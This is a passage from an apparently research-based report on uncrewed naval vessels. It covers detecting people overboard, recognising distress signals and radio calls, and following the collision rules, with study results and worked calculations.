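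Speed then limits how many chances the camera has to detect a person. A vessel at 12 knots covers 200 metres in about 32 seconds. If the person's head appears once every four seconds, the camera gets eight looks. With an independent 30% chance of detection at each look, the vessel would detect the person 94% of the time. At Corsair's top speed of 35 knots, it would search more water per hour, but it would get only about three looks and detect the person 66% of the time.

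### Drone searches in simulation

An aerial drone can solve the height problem by looking down between the waves. As it climbs, its camera covers more water but puts fewer pixels on each person. Marques and colleagues multiply the chance that the person is in the picture by the chance of detecting them if they are, and find a single altitude that maximizes the product. They calculated this altitude but did not test it over the sea.

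In *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling of Man Overboard incident*, Angelis and Boukas (2026) simulated the whole search for a person overboard. When someone is reported overboard, the ship's bridge sends a drone the last known position and the weather. The drone's software predicts an ellipse in which the person is probably drifting, and moves and enlarges it every second. Angelis and Boukas compared five search patterns and recommended one that sends the drone to the most likely parts of the ellipse first, lowers the probability assigned to places it has already checked, and lets it return to them later.

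In more than a million simulated searches, a drone flew at 20 metres per second for up to 30 minutes. With a detector that had a 30% chance of detecting a person in a video frame, the recommended search pattern found about 80% of the simulated people, compared with 52% for a plain zigzag. Averaged over all the detectors, the recommended pattern found 97% in a wind of 5 metres per second but 65% at 25 metres per second, where a simple spiral did better. The search pattern clearly affects how many people the drone finds, at least when the model of how they drift is right.

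The simulation provides much weaker evidence about detection. At an altitude of 60 metres, the camera sees a patch of water about 50 metres across. The drone crosses it in two and a half seconds and films about 75 frames. If each frame gave an independent 30% chance of detecting the person, the drone would almost certainly do so within half a second. That probably explains why a perfect detector raised the success rate only to about 83%. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because glare that hides a head in one frame usually hides it in the next. The simulated detector also never raised a false alarm.

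The 80% figure is an average over drone starts at 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes after the fall. Angelis and Boukas describe it as holding even at 20 minutes, but the late starts probably did worse. They list large-scale field tests as a future step. An uncrewed vessel would also have to launch and recover the drone without anyone on deck. If it came across strangers in the water, it would not know when or where they fell in, which it needs to start the calculation.

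### Scores on recorded footage

Developers usually score camera software on footage that people have labelled by hand. For *Vessel Re-identification and Activity Detection in Thermal Domain for Maritime Surveillance* (2024), Ginige, Gunasekara and colleagues filmed ships, smaller vessels, jet skis and people with a marine thermal camera and adapted existing software to track them. The software scored 61.2% for tracking accuracy, a measure that starts at 100% and subtracts missed objects, false detections and confused identities. It missed about a third of the labelled objects, while false detections were just under 4%. These results combine people with much larger targets, so the miss rate for people alone was probably higher. Newer software may well do better on the same footage.

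A score like this is hard to convert into a chance of rescue. Software could get the same score by detecting every swimmer in two thirds of the frames, or by detecting the same two thirds of the swimmers in every frame and never detecting the rest, who could drown. The tracking score is also an average over all the footage, with no breakdown by distance or sea state, so it can't be used to derive a sweep width.

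False alarms are also a different problem at sea than in tests, because labelled footage contains many objects while a naval vessel on patrol mostly films empty water. The complete system that Ginige and colleagues built processes two frames per second, or 172,800 frames a day. If software running at that speed falsely detected a person in one frame out of 10,000, it would raise about 17 false alarms a day. Requiring a detection to last for several frames would remove many false alarms, but it would also miss some people whose heads show only briefly between waves.

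In a useful sea trial, testers would put dummies or volunteers in the water at recorded positions. The vessel would pass them at different distances and speeds, by day and night and in several sea states, while the testers counted detections, misses and false alarms per hour. The testers would also need long runs with nobody in the water. The navy could then calculate a sweep width for each condition and use it in the coverage formula.

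### How often naval lookouts miss

The natural comparison is with lookouts on a crewed warship. The US Navy has measured how well they detect animals at sea, though the tests used whales and dolphins rather than people or small craft. *Effectiveness of Navy lookout teams in detecting marine mammals* (Oedekoven and Thomas, 2022) analysed 27 voyages between 2010 and 2019, mostly on destroyers. Trained marine mammal observers on board recorded the animals they saw and checked whether the ship's own lookout team had reported them. The team, which included officers on the bridge, did not know what the observers had seen. The US Navy's *Effectiveness of Navy Lookout Teams in Detecting Cetaceans* reports 716 usable sightings, of which 544 went into the main analysis.

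Both teams miss some animals, so comparing their lists alone would overstate how well each team detects them. Oedekoven and Thomas therefore modelled how often each kind of animal surfaces and the chance of spotting it each time. The table gives the estimated probability that a group of animals came within the stated distance of the ship before the team detected it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

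| Animals and distance | Ship's lookout team | Trained observers |
|---|---|---|
| Large baleen whales, 200 yards | 80% (74–86) | 49% (40–59) |
| Large baleen whales, 1,000 yards | 91% (87–94) | 59% (51–67) |
| Sperm whales, 200 yards | 89% (87–92) | 77% (74–80) |
| Dolphins and other small species, more than six together, 200 yards | 94% (91–100) | 83% (74–90) |

For small species in groups of six or fewer, the estimate was close to 100% for both teams. The sperm whale figures are the least direct, because there were only two sightings and Oedekoven and Thomas assumed that sperm whales are as visible at the surface as baleen whales. They also assumed that animals do not move sideways and that ships travel in a straight line. Dolphins often swim towards ships, which probably makes the results for small species look worse than they should.

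None of these percentages is the chance of missing a person. A baleen whale is much larger than a person and sends up a visible spout, but it spends much of its time under water, while a person who can keep afloat stays at the surface. The 80% chance of a whale coming within 200 yards unseen includes whales that the team spotted closer in. A sighting at that range might be too late to protect a whale from sonar but early enough to throw a person a lifebuoy. The lookouts were also on a training exercise, whereas a crew searching for a shipmate after a cry of "man overboard" would normally put far more people on deck.

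On the same ships and in the same seas, two dedicated observers detected about half of the large whales before they came within 200 yards, while the lookout teams detected about a fifth. Training and undivided attention probably explain much of the difference. The human standard for an uncrewed vessel therefore depends on which watch it is compared with. A warship's routine watch could be a fairly low standard, and an alerted crew a much higher one.

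The gap was smaller for sperm whales because no observer can see a whale during a long dive. Similarly, better software can't detect a person's head while it is hidden behind a wave, so raising the camera may help a small vessel more than retraining its detector.

The *IAMSAR Manual Volume III*, the international search and rescue handbook for ships and aircraft, requires officers to know the harmful effects of fatigue on lookouts and warns that an untrained observer seriously reduces the efficiency of an air search. Cameras have the advantage of not getting tired, but salt and spray collect on their lenses, and an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to wipe them.

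The fairest comparison would be to send a warship and an uncrewed vessel past the same dummies in the same weather. Testers would do this once without warning, to test the routine watch, and once after telling both vessels that someone was missing, to test the search.

### Recognising distress

The duty to assist applies to people in danger, but someone in the water may be a diver, a surfer or a sailor cooling off beside a yacht. Overlooking people in danger is a more serious error than mistaking a swimmer for someone who needs help. The fishing vessel that sank near the Italian warship Libra in 2013 stayed afloat for hours after its passengers first called for help, and from a distance a camera might have shown only a crowded boat. A distress call or beacon removes much of the guesswork, but not everyone in danger has one.

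The collision rules list standard visual distress signals, including red flares, orange smoke and slowly raising and lowering outstretched arms. Developers could film these and train software to recognise them. But drowning people often cannot wave because they are using their arms to keep their mouths above water. Other signs of distress depend on context, such as a boat that has stopped side-on to the waves, sits too low in the water or carries far too many people.

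Ginige and colleagues trained software to detect two activities in thermal video, swimming and "possible human trafficking". They report a mean average precision of 72.4% in their results but 62.45% in their introduction. This score is higher when the software finds more of the labelled activities, draws boxes in roughly the right place and raises fewer false alarms. The test shows that software can learn to tell some scenes at sea apart in the dark, at least in footage like its training material.

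Neither activity is the same as distress. The training examples had no labels separating swimmers in trouble from swimmers enjoying the water, so the software was not trained to tell them apart. Ginige and colleagues treat both activities as suspicious because they designed the system for maritime surveillance. A navy that reused such software would need to change how it responds to alerts. An overcrowded boat at night may carry both smugglers and people about to drown, and the duty to assist covers all of them.

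Johnson's criteria imply that a vessel usually has to move closer to judge whether someone needs help. With the camera described earlier, it could detect a head at 200 metres but would have to come within about 50 metres to recognise it as one. Seeing whether the person was struggling would take at least as much detail. At that distance the vessel starts to endanger a swimmer, so it would have to slow down. A remote operator could look at the picture, speak through a loudspeaker and listen for a reply.

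An unsupervised vessel could follow a cautious rule and treat anyone in the water far from land as in danger until there was good evidence to the contrary. A false alarm a mile off its course would delay it about ten minutes at 12 knots, there and back, which is a short delay when a life may be at stake. Close to a popular beach, the same rule would make it stop constantly for bathers. The designers would need a different rule there, which they could test by staging pairs of scenes that differ only in the danger, such as the same skiff with the same four people, first fishing and then drifting with a dead engine and taking on water. The test would have to count the boats in trouble that the software missed separately from the fishermen it disturbed, because an average of the two would hide the missed boats, which are the more dangerous mistake.

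## Tests of receiving distress calls and official instructions

Radio distress alerts and official instructions can arrive as digital data or as speech. For example, a closed area may be marked on an electronic chart, or a patrol boat may announce it in a call. Software can read the data directly and should handle it well. Speech is harder, and most published tests of how software handles it use simulated calls.

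### A distress alert through the GMDSS

Suppose a fishing boat starts to flood 15 nautical miles offshore. The skipper holds down a red button on the VHF radio, the short-range set that most seagoing craft carry. The radio sends a digital selective calling (DSC) alert, which contains the boat's nine-digit identity number, its position, the time and a code for the type of emergency. It sends every character twice, with extra bits that let a receiver detect most errors. An unsupervised vessel could plot the position within seconds, but it might still have to search, because the basic format gives latitude and longitude only in whole minutes, and a minute of latitude is a nautical mile.

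Acknowledging a distress alert by digital selective calling (DSC) makes the sending boat's radio stop repeating it, so ships normally leave the DSC acknowledgement to a coast station and reply by voice. An uncrewed vessel that acknowledged every alert automatically could stop one before a better-placed ship received it.

If the boat sinks, a satellite beacon floats free and starts transmitting. Satellites pass its signal to ground stations, which alert a rescue centre. The centre relays the alert by DSC, text or voice to nearby ships, which do not receive the satellite signal themselves. The text messages have a standard layout, but the description of the emergency is in ordinary English. Newer beacons also send AIS signals that nearby ships can plot.

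People in a life raft may have a radar transponder or an AIS transmitter to help ships find them. The transponder responds to a ship's radar signal by producing a line of 12 dots on the radar screen, which software would have to pick out from sea clutter. The AIS transmitter is easier for software to recognize because it broadcasts the raft's position with an identity number that starts with 970, along with a short text that indicates whether the signal is a test or an emergency.

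Finally, the skipper may call "Mayday" on channel 16, the international distress frequency described in *Maritime Communications* (2022), a survey of the technology. A voice call can include details that the codes leave out, such as that two people are already in the water and one is a child.

A small vessel's low antenna limits the range at which it can receive distress calls and official instructions by VHF radio. That range in nautical miles is roughly 2.2 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. If a survivor holds a radio 1 metre above the water, a boat with a 4-metre antenna could receive the call from about 7 miles away. A warship with a 25-metre antenna could receive it from about 13 miles away, and so would cover four times the area.

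### The distress signals in the collision rules

Annex IV of the collision rules lists fifteen distress signals. There appears to be no published test of automatic recognition at sea for most of the signals that people make without a radio.

| Signal | Sensor needed | Automatic recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gun or explosion about once a minute | Microphone | No test apparent |
| Continuous fog signal | Microphone | No test apparent |
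| Red star rockets, one at a time | Colour camera | No test apparent |
| SOS in Morse code, by any method | Camera, microphone or radio | Software reads clean Morse; no test apparent at sea |
| Spoken "Mayday" | VHF radio and speech software | Yes, mostly with simulated speech |
| Code flags N and C | Colour camera with zoom | No test apparent |
| Square flag with a ball above or below | Camera with zoom | No test apparent |
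| Flames on the vessel | Colour or thermal camera | No test apparent for this signal |
| Red parachute or hand flare | Colour camera | No test apparent |
| Orange smoke | Colour camera, in daylight | No test apparent |
| Arms slowly raised and lowered | Video camera | No test apparent |
| DSC alert | DSC receiver | Yes, the signal is digital |
| Satellite alert from a ship | None on board; a rescue centre relays it | Yes, on shore |
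| Satellite beacon | As above, or an AIS receiver for newer beacons | Yes, the signal is digital |
| Other approved radio signals, including radar transponders | Radar or AIS receiver | Yes for AIS; radar dots need interpretation |

A thermal camera is a poor substitute for a colour camera for identifying distress flares. It would show a red flare as a hot spot, but the white flares that sailors burn to warn ships that come too close would look much the same. To detect sound signals, the vessel needs a microphone that can pick out a distant horn over its own engines. People who have lost their radio are the most likely to use these signals, so a vessel that detects only digital alerts could miss some of the people in the worst trouble.

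### Turning radio speech into text

Researchers have few real maritime radio recordings. In *Generating Realistic, Protocol-Compliant Maritime Radio Dialogues using Self-Instruct and Low-Rank Adaptation*, Akdeniz and Nakilcioglu (2026) attribute this partly to operational sensitivity and regulation. They had a language model write distress calls using the IMO's roughly 900 standard phrases, which are meant for communication between speakers of different languages. But seafarers do not keep to these phrases, according to slides from Finland's ARPA project, so software trained only on correct calls may struggle with real ones.

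Four studies indicate how well software transcribes marine speech. Lall and Liu (2024) used recordings of officers training in Singapore (*Contextual Biasing to Improve Domain-specific Custom Vocabulary Audio Transcription without Explicit Fine-Tuning*). *Refining maritime Automatic Speech Recognition by leveraging synthetic speech* (2024) used radio traffic from the port of Hamburg. Kim, Ku and colleagues built a system that answers calls for an uncrewed ship (*AI-Driven Conversational Voice Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*). Atia, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) ran their tests on distress calls (*SeaAlert*). The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

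| Study | Speech | Noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lall and Liu | About 120 hours of simulator exercises, South-East Asian accents | Training simulator | 27.8%, or 11.1% with a maritime word list |
| *Refining maritime Automatic Speech Recognition by leveraging synthetic speech* | Hamburg port radio | Real | 13.5 points lower after training on synthetic speech |
| Kim and colleagues | Korean, spoken into a microphone | Filter and 5% white noise | 8.2% |
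| Atia and colleagues | Synthetic English calls in 109 voices | Simulated VHF noise at two levels | 29.6% and 36.2% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the languages, noise and speakers differ. The misheard words are more informative. In Singapore, the standard software turned "Keppel Control", a port control station, into "Capital control". Kim and colleagues found that most of the misheard words were names of piers and destinations. These names identify where a vessel should go or which area it should avoid.

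Lall and Liu reduced such errors by steering the software towards a list of standard maritime words and place names from charts. Retraining the software on their recordings made it slightly worse. Lall and Liu (2025) reported about 91% accuracy in a follow-up, *AI Meets Maritime Training*. A navy could load a similar list for each coast, but it would not contain the name of every fishing boat that might call for help.

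### Understanding a distress call

Atia and colleagues also tested how well software classifies calls from their transcripts. They used a language model to write 1,872 messages in four classes: distress, urgency, safety and routine. RoBERTa, the classifier that handled noise best, recognised 80% of the distress messages in the test set from the original, noise-free text. It rarely missed a distress message that contained a codeword such as "Mayday", but at the higher noise level 27% of the codewords were missing from the transcripts.

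RoBERTa also labelled only six of 15 deliberately tricky messages correctly, and it got all three drills wrong. It dates from 2019, so a newer model would probably classify the calls better. But no model can reliably restore a digit that is missing from the transcript, so even a newer one would need to use the audio or ask the caller to repeat the number.

A human reviewer checked 48 of the noisiest transcripts and found the location consistent with the original in 44 but the call sign in only eight. If errors had been spread evenly across all words, an 11-digit position would have been entirely correct less than 1% of the time. Either the digits in positions were transcribed unusually accurately or the reviewer accepted small errors. The study's automatic scoring accepted approximate matches, so it could pass a position with one wrong digit.

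A single misheard number can send a vessel to the wrong place. If the fishing boat's skipper gives a latitude of 36 degrees 15 minutes north and the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the recorded position will be off by 35 nautical miles. A vessel 8 miles from the boat could have reached it in 40 minutes at 12 knots, but would instead spend more than two hours travelling to a point at least 27 miles away. An error in the last decimal place would do little harm, since a tenth of a minute of latitude is only 185 metres.

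Software could catch many of these errors. With antennas 10 and 4 metres high, VHF range is about 11 miles, so a call received directly is unlikely to have come from 27 miles away. The vessel could also compare the spoken position with the DSC alert or read it back to the skipper. Checking the position against a chart could catch errors such as the one in a *SeaAlert* sample message, which places a grounded ship in the western suburbs of Tokyo, more than 20 kilometres from the sea.

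Radio operators on crewed warships also mishear calls, though Atia and colleagues did not test human listeners on the same audio. The nearest comparison is *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, in which Srivastava, Chou and colleagues (2024) collected about 62,000 transmissions and found that both people and software had difficulty transcribing them.

Coastguards have so far used transcription to help their officers. Marine Link's *Swedish Maritime Administration Using AI in Search and Rescue* (2022) describes a full-scale test in which software transcribed the emergency channel within a second and highlighted words such as "sinking" for operators. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Search and Rescue* (2025) proposes similar help for Irish watch officers, who run the coast radio stations while coordinating rescues. The U.S. Coast Guard is evaluating live transcripts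 that staff can check against what they heard. In all three cases a person can notice when a transcript makes no sense, but an unsupervised vessel would have nobody to do that.

### Answering an official call

Kim and colleagues built the system that comes closest to what a vessel would need when a patrol boat calls. It transcribes the call, finds the most similar prepared scenario and adds AIS data about nearby ships. A language model then writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The replies were appropriate in 96.3% of test cases. Transcribing a ten-second call took 0.4 seconds and finding a scenario took about four seconds, which is fast enough for a conversation.

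This result is promising for routine port traffic, but the system made many more errors when a request fell outside its scenarios. A patrol boat's warning about a firing area that opened yesterday might well fall outside them. The 96.3% figure measures whether the reply was appropriate, so it isn't evidence that a ship would then make the right turn. The test used no real radio, and Kim and colleagues say future tests should use it.

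People on other ships also have to trust what an autonomous ship tells them. Norwegian researchers tested a talking autonomous ship in a simulator, and *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* describes its answers as coherent. But Boerger (2025) reported in *AI in marine radio* that participants trusted it much less than they trusted a human officer. A ferry captain who doubts that an autonomous ship will turn as announced may make a conflicting turn to be safe.

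A British trial is closer to naval use. *Marine AI looks to give uncrewed vessels a voice* (The Naval Architect, 2025) reports that the software company Marine AI planned to put a language model on a 12-metre uncrewed vessel off Plymouth and Portsmouth, with defence ministry backing. The vessel was to communicate with the Royal Navy's test ship Patrick Blackett and uncrewed submarine Excalibur. The article announced the trial but gave no results.

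### False alerts and forged messages

A distress message may be false even if it is transcribed perfectly. People set off beacons by accident, and some make hoax calls. In an older gCaptain article, Honings of the US Coast Guard described a growing number of hoaxes on channel 16 and the difficulty of locating the callers. Ordinary DSC and AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) notes that AIS may be vulnerable to spoofing (sending false data). A rival could imitate a life raft's AIS transmitter and draw a naval vessel away from its patrol.

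Rescue services use judgement to assess doubtful alerts. The U.S. Coast Guard no longer lets the form of an alert automatically determine how serious an emergency is, and its coordinators now weigh all the circumstances. An unsupervised vessel could follow a cruder version of this approach by relaying every alert, heading towards the position and looking for confirmation on the way, such as a radar echo or a second signal from the same direction. If an alert from 10 miles away proved false, the vessel would lose about an hour and forty minutes on the round trip at 12 knots. A rival could send false alerts every day, just as it could send fake orders to leave.

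Digital signatures can expose forged messages. The sender's equipment uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message and the time, and attaches this signature to the message. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, which a trusted authority has certified. If anyone alters the message, the check fails, and the time stamp exposes a recorded message that someone has sent again. AIS messages have little room for a signature. A standard position report is 168 bits long and a common type of signature is 512 bits, so signing each report would make it about four times as long.

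The VHF data exchange system (VDES), the intended successor to AIS, can carry much more data, including signatures. IMO adopted performance standards for it in May 2026. From 1 January 2028 merchant ships may carry it in place of AIS, but need not (ABS, *Brief*, 2026). Unsigned messages will therefore remain common for years. The annual test in the amended SOLAS rules covers a set's programming, sensor connections and radio performance, but does not mention checking signatures.

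Signatures are more useful for official instructions than for distress calls. A vessel could reasonably be cautious about an unsigned order to leave an area, at least where the local authorities normally sign their messages. It could not ignore an unsigned Mayday, because people on a sinking yacht may have only an old handheld radio that cannot sign messages. A valid signature also proves only who sent a message. A genuine ship with a faulty navigation receiver would send a false position with a valid signature.

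### How coastal rules reach a vessel

Most coastal rules are available to a ship before anyone calls it by radio. Electronic charts show depths, traffic lanes and restricted areas, and the national hydrographic offices that make the charts regularly issue corrections. Books of sailing directions describe local rules and reporting procedures. Coastal States broadcast urgent warnings as text, by radio near the coast and by satellite further out. Vessel traffic services, which monitor shipping in busy waters, mostly give advice and instructions by voice.

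Vessels should miss fewer satellite warnings once the SOLAS amendments that IMO adopted in May 2026 enter into force, which is expected at the start of 2028. A vessel's terminal works with a particular satellite provider, so it may not receive a warning that a government sends only through another provider. Under the amendments, governments undertake to broadcast safety information through every recognised satellite service operating in their area.

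The International Hydrographic Organization is replacing the older chart format with the S-100 family of standards, which lets software read much more of this information. Merchant ships have been able to use S-100 chart displays since January 2026, and displays installed from January 2029 must support the standard. S-100 data files can also carry digital signatures, so a vessel can check who issued its charts.

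| Information | Usual form today | S-100 standard | What may remain in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depths, lanes and boundaries | Electronic chart | S-101 | Notes on local conditions |
| New hazards and temporary closures | Broadcast text and printed notices | S-124 | Requests such as "wide berth requested" |
| Protected areas | Charts and sailing directions | S-122 | Detailed local regulations |
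| Reporting points and traffic services | Radio lists and sailing directions | S-127 | Exceptions and special permissions |
| Live instructions | Voice | No full equivalent | Almost everything |

Many rules fit the new format well. France's order on anchoring and stopping, for example, consists of an area, a minimum ship length and a list of restricted actions, all of which software could read. An S-124 warning could give the outline and dates of the firing area, and the vessel could plan a route around it before the patrol boat needed to call. This would work only if the coastal State published the warning in that format and the vessel received it.

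The U.S. Coast Guard already uses VDES equipment to send anchorages and active security zones as data, though so far only to its own and partner agencies' craft. Ships could use the same system to exchange planned routes that both people and software can read, as *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes. If a foreign naval vessel shared its route through a strait, the coast station would have less reason to ask where it was going, but many navies would be reluctant to reveal their routes.

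Work on automating the traffic controller's side of the conversation is also at an early stage. *VTS-LLM* (2025) presents a language model that answers controllers' questions about ships in a database, and leaves interpreting vessels' calls to future work. For now, an uncrewed vessel has to understand human controllers, who speak freely and change instructions as traffic moves. To follow an instruction such as "Keep clear of the dredger until she has finished", the vessel must know which ship is the dredger, how much room she needs and how to tell when she has finished. If it could not work this out, it would have to ask, and asking too often in a crowded channel would create a problem for the controller.

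## Simulations and sea trials of obeying the collision rules

When ships meet at sea, their officers usually don't speak to each other. Each officer works out what the collision rules require and expects the other ship to follow them. Software can do much of this with simple geometry when only two ships are involved and both follow the rules. Human crews sometimes break them. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the rules were the largest contributing factor. The analysis covers only collisions, so it can't show how often crews follow the rules.

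### How software chooses a manoeuvre

Collision-avoidance software typically repeats six steps throughout a voyage:

1. Track other vessels. The software combines radar echoes, camera pictures and AIS reports into one track per vessel, with an estimated position, course and speed.
2. Predict how close each vessel will come, and when.
3. Classify each encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking.
4. Assign the roles. In a crossing or overtaking encounter, one vessel gives way and the other stands on, which means that it keeps its course and speed. In a head-on encounter both turn to starboard.
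5. Choose a manoeuvre. The software predicts the results of many possible courses and speeds, rejects those that break a rule or pass too close, and picks the one that costs least.
6. Monitor the result until the other vessel is past and clear.

The second step uses two formulas. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. After time t the other vessel is at r + vt, and the square of its distance is |r|² + 2t(r·v) + t²|v|². The term r·v is the dot product: multiply the two eastward parts, multiply the two northward parts, and add the results. The distance is smallest when

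t = −(r·v) ÷ |v|²

and the distance at that moment is

d = |r + vt|

A negative t means the vessels are already moving apart. If both have the same course and speed, v is zero and the formula fails, so the software has to treat the distance as constant.

Suppose own ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 3 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of it, steering west at 12 knots. In (east, north) coordinates, the other ship's relative position r is (3, 4). Its velocity is (−12, 0) and own ship's is (0, 12), so the relative velocity v is (−12, −12). Then r·v is −84 and |v|² is 288, so the closest approach comes after 84 ÷ 288 = 0.292 hours, or 17.5 minutes. At that time r is (−0.5, 0.5), so the ships are about 0.7 nautical miles apart.

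The other ship is 37 degrees to starboard of own ship's bow. Neither ship is overtaking, which would mean approaching from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, and they are far from meeting head-on, so this is a crossing. The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and should avoid passing ahead, so own ship should pass behind the other.

The next table applies the same formulas to own ship's options, assuming that it turns or slows instantly.

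| Own ship's action | Closest approach | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.7 miles | 17.5 minutes |
| Turn 30° to starboard at once | 2.0 miles | 13 minutes |
| Make the same turn 10 minutes later | 1.2 miles | 15 minutes |
| Turn 30° to port at once | 0.6 miles | 25 minutes |
| Slow to 6 knots at once | 2.2 miles | 20 minutes |

Turning to port brings the ships slightly closer and keeps them near each other for longer. Slowing gives the most room, but the other crew would take longer to notice it than a turn, and the rules call for action that others can readily see. Waiting ten minutes leaves 0.8 miles less room, which is a good reason for the rule that a ship must give way early.

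The prediction depends on accurate tracking. If the software misjudged the other ship's course by 5 degrees, it would predict a closest approach of 0.5 or 0.9 miles, depending on the direction of the error. The rules also set no minimum passing distance in miles. Under them, a risk of collision exists if the other ship's compass bearing does not appreciably change, and here it changes by about 3 degrees in the first five minutes. Software with a half-mile limit would detect no risk and carry on. An officer on the other ship who wanted a full mile would then see a vessel failing to give way.

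Uncrewed vessels get no special priority under the collision rules. According to an opinion article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, most are ordinary power-driven vessels. They could claim to be "not under command", which would oblige most other vessels to keep clear, only if something exceptional, such as a breakdown, stopped them from manoeuvring. The normal delay in steering a vessel remotely would not count. This reading is sensible, because otherwise a navy could gain right of way by using a slow radio link.

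### Rules that are hard to code

Rule 2 requires good seamanship, which involves more than avoiding other ships. If a sandbank lay to starboard in the worked example, software that avoids only other ships would steer the vessel onto it. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) handles both dangers together, but seamanship also covers things that no chart shows. For example, an experienced officer may notice that the other ship is about to slow down to pick up a pilot. The vessel could follow the ordinary rules into a collision if designers make Rule 2's exception for immediate danger too narrow, but other crews could no longer predict what it will do if they make the exception too broad.

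Some researchers turn the vague words in the rules into graded values. *Review of Explainable Decision Support* describes a method that uses the vessels' distance, relative speed and manoeuvring ability to produce an "avoidance degree", such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust", with a level of confidence. A remote operator could understand this quickly. But someone still has to decide which distances call for strong avoidance, and two good captains might choose differently.

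Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing" and by all other suitable means. The U.S. Naval Institute article accepts that these words do not plainly require a person on board, but argues, citing navigation handbooks and court decisions, that the maritime community reads them as requiring one. In the Ariadne case of 1872, the US Supreme Court placed the highest importance on the lookout's duty. In a 2011 judgment on the collision of the Samco Europe and the MSC Prestige, an English judge wrote that safe navigation still requires a good visual lookout as well as electronic aids.

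Those cases are good evidence that radar alone is not enough, but weaker evidence against cameras and microphones, because the courts were judging conventional ships whose crews should have been looking out. The article also argues that satellite links are too unreliable for a remote lookout to watch "at all times". That is a strong objection to remote steering, but it does not apply to a vessel whose cameras, microphones and software are all on board. A better test for such a vessel is whether it detects what a competent lookout would. The article proposes new international rules that could require an all-round infrared camera and a microphone tuned to ships' sound signals. This would help, but the rules would also need to specify how well the equipment must work.

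Rule 17 governs the stand-on ship, whose duties change as the danger grows. At first, it must keep its course and speed. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking proper action, and must manoeuvre when the other ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rule gives no distances for these changes.

Two ships on a collision course, crossing at right angles at 12 knots each, close at about 17 knots, or a mile every three and a half minutes. A stand-on vessel that waits until they are 2 miles apart has seven minutes left, but at half a mile it has less than two. Acting too early is also dangerous. If the stand-on vessel turns to port just as the other finally turns to starboard, they may turn towards each other, which is why Rule 17 discourages that port turn. Software can compare the other ship's movements with the turn it should be making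 and sound at least five short blasts, the signal for doubt, but it cannot easily determine whether the other officer is asleep or about to turn.

*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) shows the give-way and stand-on roles working well when both vessels cooperate. In one crossing, the give-way vessel at first planned to go straight because the stand-on vessel had not started moving. Two seconds later the stand-on vessel was moving, and the give-way vessel turned to starboard. The give-way vessel's planner predicted that the stand-on vessel would keep its course, and the stand-on vessel's planner predicted that the other would pass behind it. Both predictions were correct, but both vessels were running the planner, and a fishing skipper who is sorting the catch would be much harder to predict.

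When several ships meet, the rules can require conflicting actions. Suppose a third ship in the worked example approaches from own ship's port side. Own ship should keep its course for that ship and turn for the other, but it cannot do both. The rules deal mainly with pairs of ships, and ten ships make 45 pairs. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a study of a simulated collision-avoidance system, the ship resolves such conflicts by taking avoiding actions in order of priority. This produces a decision quickly, but a turn made to avoid the first ship may create a danger with the second.

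Fishing fleets combine all these problems. A power-driven vessel must keep clear of a boat that is fishing with gear that limits its ability to manoeuvre, but this duty doesn't apply to a fishing boat going home. Lights and shapes show which boats are fishing, if the crews display them. Straight-line prediction also works badly, because fishing boats follow the fish. If a trawler moving at 4 knots reverses course, after 15 minutes it is 2 miles from its predicted position. The nets behind it may not show on any sensor. If forty boats work in a line 8 miles long, the average gap is about 0.2 miles, so software that must keep half a mile from every boat has to go around the fleet or stop. A good officer might slow down, post extra lookouts and find a way through.

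### Results in simulation

*JaxNaviSim* (2026) reports one of the larger recent tests, with 7,600 episodes of an anchorage task in a simulator built on recorded ship movements. In an average episode, at least 32 cargo ships and tankers came within a mile. The test compared two ways of steering with the same trained model, FM-BC and PAR, and counted collisions once per other vessel in each episode.

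| Other vessel | Collisions under FM-BC | Collisions under PAR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored | 1,837 | 38 | 98% |
| Moving | 232 | 56 | 76% |
| All | 2,069 | 94 | 95% |

Most of this large improvement is in avoiding anchored ships, which doesn't require the two ships to agree on who gives way. The collision rules matter most between moving ships, where about a quarter of the collisions remained with PAR. Up to one PAR episode in 81 ended in a collision, which would be an alarming rate for a real ship visiting an anchorage. The counts don't record which vessel was at fault, and they come from a single training run, so they are better for comparing the two methods than for predicting accidents at sea.

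Testers can also search for failures. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment*, the ship under test follows a straight route while a search program changes the paths of the ships around it to find ones that end in a collision. The method treats the system as a black box, so a navy could test a manufacturer's software without seeing the code. This finds weaknesses faster than waiting for them to appear in ordinary traffic, but it can't show how often they would matter at sea. Some of the collisions may also be unavoidable. If another ship turns across the bow at 100 metres, even an expert captain might hit it, so engineers have to separate those cases from the system's mistakes.

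*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning* reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters with no collisions or breaches of the rules. The planner ran on both vessels and recalculated ten times a second. But a planner that failed in 14% of encounters would have about a 5% chance of completing twenty without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand encounters, testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. Simulation is the only practical way to run that many, and the result would apply only to the kinds of encounter simulated.

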